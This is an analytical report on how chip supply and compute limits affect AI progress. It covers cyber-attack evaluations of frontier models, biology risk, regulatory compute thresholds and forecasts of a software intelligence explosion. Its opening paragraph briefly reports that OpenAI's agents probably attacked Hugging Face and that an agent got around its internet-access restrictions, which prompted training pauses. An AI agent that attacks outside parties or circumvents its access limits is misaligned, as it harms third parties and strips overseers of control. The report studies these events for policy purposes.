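The best-known American delays of 2026 were at OpenAI, which gave safety and security as its reasons, not a lack of chips. In July it found that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it said that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause in training and running its most capable models with tools, after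 an agent got around restrictions on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

During its pause, OpenAI kept its chips, so it could use some of them for safety research or other permitted work and resume training at full speed once it was satisfied with its safeguards. It could also choose which work to stop, whereas a chip shortage slows harmless and dangerous projects alike. But OpenAI could end its pause whenever it liked, while DeepSeek could only work around part of its shortage.

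## How much compute measured hazardous capabilities have needed

A chip shortage that delays the general progress of a developer's models by a few months could delay one hazardous capability by more than that and another by less. Cyberattack capabilities are the best measured, because testers can have a model attack a simulated network and record how far it gets. A comparable test in biology requires people to do laboratory work, so there are far fewer results.

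### Attacks on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

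Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. No model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare models on shorter cyber tasks. A tester who had stopped at that limit on The Last Ones would have concluded that no model could finish it.

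AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, on the shorter tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Before November 2025, larger budgets rarely made much difference, because many models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failure. Developers therefore had to improve their models before anyone could use a lot of inference compute to carry out a successful attack.

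Across its own cyber tasks and another organisation's software tasks, AISI found that the smallest number of tokens any model needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. A 20-hour attack should therefore take tens of millions of tokens, which fits the results on The Last Ones.

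### Better models or more tokens

Better models made a large difference even with the same token budget. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps on The Last Ones, while Mythos Preview, released about two months later, averaged 22.

The same model could also complete much longer tasks when given more tokens. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours.

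With 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of task that the best models could handle doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. At that rate, models would take about 13 months (2.8 doublings) to improve from 2 hours to 14, the same gain that came from using 20 times as many tokens. An attacker with only a twentieth of the tokens would therefore have to wait about 13 months for a model that did as well. The wait may now be shorter, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above the trend.

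In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared successive generations of models. On 71 short cyber tasks, newer models solved more tasks, solved them more reliably and used fewer tokens per solution. Across all the subjects in the study, the token savings were less consistent than the other gains. Most of the progress therefore came from models becoming able to do harder things, and running an older model for longer would not have produced the same results.

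The two versions of Mythos Preview support this. The April version was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer one levelled off before the limit. Both had the same budget, so the newer version did better because Anthropic had improved the model. The rise from 3 successes to 6 is weak evidence by itself. If nine successes were spread at random over two sets of ten attempts, then more than a third of the time one set would have at least three more than the other. The newer version's success on the second network makes chance a less likely explanation.

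Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, but after far fewer steps. Past those points, extra tokens helped neither model, so a model's quality limits what inference compute can achieve.

Attackers can partly overcome this limit by trying again. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. On a real network, though, each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack. AISI's early test networks had no active defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms.

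### A better-defended network

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The newer GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429, about two and a half times as much.

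The change from never succeeding to always succeeding may exaggerate the difference between the models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% on the company's individual network attack tasks, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Small gains in reliability at each step can decide whether a long attack succeeds.

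The test conditions also made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

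Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but OpenAI placed the model in its Critical category for cyber security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines that category to include models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have taken into account what the model could do with more effort than Irregular's tests involved.

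### How much compute an attack takes

A single attack needs very little computing power by the standards of AI developers. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token. With 49 billion active parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 100 million tokens take about 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about a millionth of the compute used in V4-Pro's initial training, and one chip running at the speed assumed earlier would perform that many operations in about seven hours. The real time would be longer because chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, and a model this large has to be spread over several chips.

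Prices are also low. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, the weakest of the three. A chip shortage could limit how many networks an attacker targets at once, but it would hardly prevent a single attack by someone who already had a capable model.

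The training compute this capability requires is harder to estimate, because AISI's reports give tokens and prices for each model but not its training compute. Going by DeepSeek's published figures, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, before later refinements. It roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on AISI's short cyber tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the long attack, The Last Ones. With the methods of early 2026, about 10²⁵ FLOP was therefore enough for many individual cyber skills. DeepSeek may have trained V4-Pro less on long tasks, so the model's poor result on The Last Ones doesn't show that long attacks need more training compute.

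### Biology and chemistry

Some biological models need very little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. That was about a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in the same year. The example training run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP uses 350,000 times as much compute as AlphaFold did. A single modern chip could train AlphaFold in about three days.

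AlphaFold is a research tool, but the paper suggests that related models, which predict how pathogens interact with their hosts, could help someone develop a biological weapon without a large training budget. AlphaFold dates from 2020 and developers have since trained larger biological models, so the difference is not always this extreme. Still, a limit on chips that seriously hindered the developers of general models might barely affect a laboratory that builds specialised ones.

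Specialised models are mostly useful to people who know what to ask and can act on the answer. The worry with general models is that they could guide a beginner through work that normally requires training. Researchers tested this in a randomised trial, reported in February 2026, that gave laboratory tasks to 153 novices and let some of them use AI models. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

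The result suggests that a lack of practical skill held the novices back. If so, a developer with more chips could have trained a more knowledgeable model without helping them much. But if the two groups were about equal in size, only four people with AI and five without it finished, and a trial with so few successes would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, when no model could finish The Last Ones, so it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

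The British government's account is more alarming. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done. The systems also outscored researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge. This account and the less alarming evidence could both be right, since a model might help a beginner with a single procedure but not with a whole sequence, where one failure ruins everything that follows.

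In 2026, developers were more cautious about concluding that their models had dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry than in cyber attack. Anthropic set out its safety tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in a system card in June. It concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Less than three months later, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber attack. The comparison is loose because the companies define their thresholds differently and are assessing their own products. Anthropic's conclusion does fit the novice trial, because well-resourced attackers are the most likely to have the equipment and trained staff that a beginner lacks.

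Extra inference compute may also help less in biology. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the inference budget well beyond its usual level added about 12 percentage points on difficult mathematics problems but only 0.3 points on a test of medical conversations. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. A model has far fewer chances to correct itself when an experiment takes days to show whether it worked. However, medical conversations are a poor stand-in for laboratory work, and nobody has directly measured how much extra inference compute helps with weapons-related tasks.

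### Who gains a capability first, and who gains it later

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, distinguishes two effects of more efficient training methods. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of ability, while the performance effect lets the largest developers go beyond it. Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability, X, takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, that a worse one, Y, takes ten times as much, and that three developers have fixed training budgets. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute required for each capability falls tenfold every 2.1 years.

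| | Today | After 2.1 years | After 4.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for X | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Compute needed for Y | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Developer with 10²⁶ FLOP | X | X and Y | X, Y and beyond |
| Developer with 10²⁵ FLOP | Neither | X | X and Y |
| Developer with 10²⁴ FLOP | Neither | Neither | X |

The number of developers with X rises from one to three, but the largest developer stays 2.1 years ahead of the next. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that in reality its lead could grow, because the biggest spenders have historically increased their budgets faster than everyone else. If the largest developer raised its training compute 4.5-fold a year while the others kept theirs constant, after 2.1 years it would have 235 times as much as the second developer. The second would then need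 about five years to reach the level the leader had at that point.

AISI's tests show both effects on a much shorter timescale. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to Forkast. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, about three months earlier. By July, the leading American models were averaging 28.5 of the 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In December, OpenAI's models broke into the harder network.

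The gap was short partly because Moonshot had kept improving its models, whereas the developers in the worked example have fixed budgets. The example also assumes that developers have only the models they train themselves. But Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights, so other developers could use the model without training it.

The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has an upper limit. Once two models can both break into a particular network every time, the better one is no more dangerous to the network's owner, except that it may be quicker or cheaper. In cyber security, the leaders can at least use their head start to find and repair weaknesses. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, so defenders may have about a year or less. A head start may help less in biology. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that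 even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

### Legal thresholds set in training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model and reducing serious risks. Lawmakers can apply such a rule before anyone has tested the model, and a developer can usually tell in advance whether a training run will exceed the threshold.

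The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a poor guide to hazard, at least for cyber attack. GPT-4 was probably the first model to exceed it, in 2023. A year later, according to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. V4-Pro's initial training took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it is far more capable. The Act counts cumulative compute, so DeepSeek's later training of V4-Pro may have brought the total above the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. But a regulator who relied on the threshold alone could easily have treated the weaker model as the greater risk.

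To keep covering the same capability, a compute threshold would have to fall as quickly as methods improve. After three years, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²³ if efficiency triples each year, or to 10²² if it rises tenfold each year. A lower threshold would also cover many harmless models. If governments banned training above it, they would have to monitor smaller groups of chips too, which Barnett expects to be more difficult and intrusive.

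A fixed threshold that covers the largest developers' models still gives governments early warning, because these developers usually reach new capabilities first. Heim and Pilz argue that oversight of these developers can deal with the most severe risks "at least for a time". Governments need other measures to control the later spread of a capability, because the models that later gain it may be well below the threshold.

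A general compute threshold is far too high for specialised biological models. President Biden's executive order on AI, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, therefore required developers to report general models above 10²⁶ operations but set the limit at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. AlphaFold used a thousandth of that lower figure. A limit low enough to include it would mean regulating a calculation that one modern chip can finish in three days, so regulators would do better to consider what these models do and what data they were trained on.

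Training thresholds also leave out inference compute. Barnett suggests that if dangerous uses needed a great deal of it, they might be possible only on large clusters that governments were already monitoring. AISI's results suggest that cyber attacks don't need that much, since one attempt costs a few hundred dollars at most.

Inference budgets also matter for the tests that a threshold triggers. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A developer who tested it only with the smaller budget could meet a legal duty to look for dangerous capabilities and still miss one that an attacker could find with a few more runs. A rule that requires testing would therefore need to specify how many tokens the tester must allow.

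## What models predict if compute stops growing

The total computing power available to AI developers has grown almost every year, so nobody has seen what happens to progress when it stops growing. Forecasters and economists use models to estimate the effect. Their estimates differ mainly because they disagree about whether researchers, human or artificial, can keep finding better algorithms with the chips they already have.

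### Limits on supply

Compute could grow more slowly even if no government restricted it. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that larger projects have longer lead times, meaning that more time passes between planning a project and using the result. It gave these estimates:

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
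| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once. Epoch AI expects them to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next. If every tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, growth slows by itself. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that pace it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's best guess was about 2035.

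A shortage of one component can hold up all the others. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Barnett notes that only a handful of suppliers make the fast, high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need or the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Local opposition can also stop construction. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

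The slowdown had not clearly begun by then. The same paper cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3 times a year. Determined companies can also shorten lead times. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one or two years is typical. Epoch AI conceded that the effect might be only half as large as it had estimated. It also expected that developers could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training. That would leave a smaller share for experiments, so the search for better algorithms might slow before the growth in training compute did.

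### How a slowdown would affect time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how long such a slowdown would delay AI progress. They measured progress by the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time. The evaluation organisation METR measures this length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their model has two equations:

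Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ Eᵐ / Aⁿ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

If experimental compute (E) stays constant, efficiency (A) keeps rising, but ever more slowly. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if experimental compute does too, and its growth rate then settles at m/n times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experimental compute grow together. Since time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, they infer that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

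Whitfill and colleagues left researchers out of the second equation because compute is plausibly the main bottleneck and the model is simpler without them. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out runaway software improvement. Their forecast therefore can't be used as evidence that a compute shortage would prevent it.

The researchers partly tested the first equation on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share nearly the same methods but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, the test covered only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

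The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than if the trend had continued. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the work towards them happens during the slowdown. For instance, if growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late.

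When the model included human researchers, halving compute growth reduced time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Changing the shape of the first equation had a larger effect. The model families showed some sign of diminishing returns at the highest levels of compute, and when the researchers allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

The forecast may date the milestones too late. It assumes that time horizons had been doubling every seven months, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a range of four to seven months. If time horizons were doubling faster than the forecast assumes, the milestones would come earlier, some of them before the slowdown. Faster doubling would not by itself contradict the rule that time horizons grow in proportion to compute.

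The second equation also gives a rough idea of what would happen if compute stopped growing completely. Suppose efficiency had been tripling every year and m/n is about 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite. If m is one, so that twice the experiments bring twice the progress, efficiency would rise 3.1-fold over two years of constant experimental compute, instead of ninefold. If m is one half, it would rise 4.3-fold. A freeze would therefore slow algorithmic progress from threefold a year to an average of about 1.8-fold or 2.1-fold, unless something other than compute sped it up.

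### Whether researchers can replace chips

AI systems might speed up AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, and progress accelerates without extra hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback loop could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The main objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas.

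Economists analyse this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. The usual one here is:

Y = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ

In this formula, Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is cognitive labour, the thinking that people and AI systems do. All three equal one today. The number p measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − p), instead. If p is above zero, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If p is below zero, Lᵖ falls towards zero as labour grows, and progress approaches a maximum speed that only more compute can raise.

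The table shows how many times faster than today software would improve if labour grew and compute did not.

| p | σ | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 316 | No maximum |

Epoch AI has cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a p of −0.4. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only six times as fast. Progress would then slow again as ideas became harder to find.

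In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research. They used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to cheaper compute by using proportionally much more of it per researcher, the two are good substitutes. On this measure, the elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

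They then measured research compute differently, by how many training runs of the largest size it could support, because useful experiments may have to grow as models do. This gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two results conflict because the price of a single operation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they were choosing to use it in place of people, but if experiments were getting more expensive, companies apparently could not do without them.

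The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The assumed ratio also looks doubtful because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs.

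Under the same formula, the effect of a compute shortage depends heavily on how easily labour can replace experiments. A laboratory that lost 90% of its research compute but kept all its researchers would slow to about 46% of its original pace if σ is 2.58, 32% if σ is one, and 24% if AI research resembles manufacturing. If labour can't replace experiments at all, the pace would fall to 10%.

### Davidson's objections to the bottleneck

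Tom Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he points out that economists usually estimate p from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find easier substitution, because businesses reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

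He also argues that the estimates count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best as it would if they were all average. The survey was small and hypothetical, but it suggests why hiring more factory workers might be a poor comparison.

Davidson also objects that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This would not help if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because better algorithms do not increase the number of those they can run. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over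 the past ten years. The world could therefore run fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

Two points weaken that answer. The leading companies were raising their spending quickly, so each may have been able to run as many large experiments as before, even if fewer were possible worldwide. Part of the measured progress also depended on larger training runs.

Davidson's estimate of p, between −0.2 and 0, depends heavily on his belief that unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up progress at least 30-fold. He suggests they might do this by, for example, running smaller experiments, finding better designs and stopping unpromising runs early. He admits that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more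 hardware, at 10 to 40%. On these estimates, a compute bottleneck would probably have little effect at first and a large one later. The table supports this, since his range of p gives speeds of 6 to 10 at 100 times today's labour, but 20 to 316 at 100,000 times.

Whitfill agreed in an online discussion that the ease of substitution might change over time, so that a feedback loop could start and then fizzle out. *Modeling a Constant Compute Automated AI R and D Process* raises a more basic problem with the debate. The production function describes what a given mix of inputs produces at one moment. It leaves out how accumulated discoveries make the same chips and researchers more productive later, and those gains would drive an explosion. A low σ therefore makes an explosion less likely but does not by itself rule it out.

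### Whether the loop is strong enough

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues tried to avoid the dispute about substitution by measuring the whole loop. In their model, progress accelerates without extra inputs if the product of three quantities is greater than one. One is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort, which they put at about one because both have roughly tripled each year. Another is how much capability rises with efficiency. They found that capability, measured on Epoch AI's index, rises about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold.

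For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each extra point of capability would have to increase research effort by at least one divided by 6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the effect of AI on productivity was unclear. That implies an increase of about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop was very likely too weak to sustain itself over that period. But 9% is an average, and they expect the increase per point to be growing.

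In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They quickly found cheap improvements, but their results levelled off once spending on each run reached a few thousand dollars. Paying people for the same work brought steadier returns. If other research is similar, automation would give a developer with a fixed stock of chips easy gains at first, then slower progress.

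Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, reached a less reassuring result in October 2026. In his model, AI systems can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. Progress keeps accelerating with fixed compute and staff only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the work that AI systems can do on the same chips and the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research. He estimates that each doubling of effort produces 1.07 doublings of the first and 3.45 of the second, with wide margins of error. Across many runs using values drawn from the plausible range, progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases.

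The result depends mostly on how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. No explosion occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. "Compute" in this model means only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, so the 49% estimate assumes that neither is a bottleneck, and the chance is lower if either shortage is serious.

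### Whether a freeze would end in a jump

OpenAI and others worry about an overhang of unused chips, and a simple calculation illustrates how large it might be. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 225-fold over two years.

If governments freeze training compute for those two years while factories keep making chips, and efficiency keeps improving at the same pace, effective compute rises only ninefold. When the freeze ends, developers switch on all the stored chips and their training compute rises 25-fold. Effective compute then reaches 225 times its original level, the same as it would have been without the freeze. The jump equals about 14 months of normal progress (ln 25 / ln 15 ≈ 1.19 years).

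If the freeze also slows efficiency growth to 1.5 times a year, efficiency rises only 2.25-fold. Once all the chips are switched on, effective compute is about 56 times its original level, a quarter of what it would have been. Developers need about six months of normal progress to make up the difference. If efficiency instead grows 1.8 times a year, as Whitfill and colleagues' equation gives for the higher value of m, the lasting delay is just under five months.

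The outcome changes if the government restricts production instead. The table compares full production with fivefold growth in the stock of chips over the two years and with no growth at all. It assumes normal growth resumes as soon as the freeze ends.

| Chips built during the freeze | Jump in compute | Equivalent normal progress | Lasting delay, efficiency 3 times a year | Lasting delay, efficiency 1.5 times a year |
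|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as usual | 25-fold | 14 months | None | 6 months |
| Enough for fivefold growth | 5-fold | 7 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| None | None | None | 14 months | 20 months |

A smaller stockpile makes the jump smaller and the lasting delay longer by the same amount. Production would probably also take time to recover. If companies had closed plants or stopped ordering equipment, Epoch AI's lead times suggest that restoring supply could take years, which would make the delay longer than in the table. Even a freeze on use alone might reduce the stockpile, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training.

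In this example, developers never get ahead of where they would have been without the freeze. Society has more time before each level of capability arrives, but less time between the last levels. People who worry about overhangs therefore have to show that the sudden change does more harm than the extra time does good. Their case is stronger if governments and companies learn to manage AI mainly by living with slightly more capable systems each year, and weaker if safety researchers can make good use of two years with existing models.

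Scale-dependent algorithms could make the jump larger. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms are useless in this case until there is enough compute to run them. If A and T both start at one and T stays there, capability does not rise during the freeze, even if researchers improve A ninefold. When T jumps to 25, capability jumps to 225, so two years of progress arrive at once. However, researchers would have little reason to develop methods they couldn't use, and no way to check that they worked, so A would probably improve much less than ninefold.

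One way to test the overhang argument is to look for other technologies that advanced suddenly after a shortage ended. The history of weapons computing has no clear example. Los Alamos tested a hydrogen device soon after it got fast computers, but it had also just found a workable design. The French designers were held back by a missing idea rather than a lack of computers. After the United States relaxed its supercomputer controls in 1996, officials did not measure how much Chinese weapons designers gained.

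These cases are weak evidence against an overhang in AI, where a developer with a known method can turn stored chips directly into a better model. The jump would take time, because developers would have to install the chips, solve problems that arise only in larger runs, and train for months. Governments could also release the chips in stages. If they spread the 25-fold increase over two further years on top of normal growth, training compute would grow 25-fold a year instead of fivefold.

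### Whether governments can wait

A government unsure whether it needs to limit compute might prefer to decide later. Barnett argued in August 2026 that this option may disappear, because better algorithms could eventually let developers train a dangerous model on groups of chips too small to monitor.

How soon a small cluster could train a dangerous model depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Eight chips running for a year at the speed assumed earlier perform about 10²³ FLOP. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, efficiency has to improve a thousandfold before eight chips, a cluster assumed to be too small for governments to monitor, can train it in a year. That takes 6.3 years at the lowest rate Barnett cites, threefold a year, and about 20 months at the highest, 60-fold a year. If a compute limit slowed efficiency growth to 1.5 times a year, it would take 17 years.

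Imposing limits early could therefore keep them workable for longer, but this assumes that people still do most of the research. Barnett thinks governments could interview leading researchers about their work, since relatively few people can advance the most capable models. Interviews would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. Those systems would also need only inference compute to look for better algorithms, and small clusters might provide enough.

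Developers could also evade a limit on individual clusters by training one model across many clusters, each small enough to be legal. Governments might respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by looking for suspicious data traffic between them. A government that expected a ban could undermine it by stockpiling chips beforehand, which would give its country an overhang of its own, outside the reach of inspectors.

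Barnett thinks some of these changes are much harder to reverse than others. A government can resume inspections it has stopped, but researchers can't forget an efficient algorithm. He also warns that governments will have no clear sign that they have waited too long. He therefore recommends measures that would cost relatively little now, such as recording where AI chips are, building location checks into new ones and keeping chip production in a few places. None of these measures would slow AI development by itself, so a government could adopt them before deciding whether a slowdown is worthwhile.
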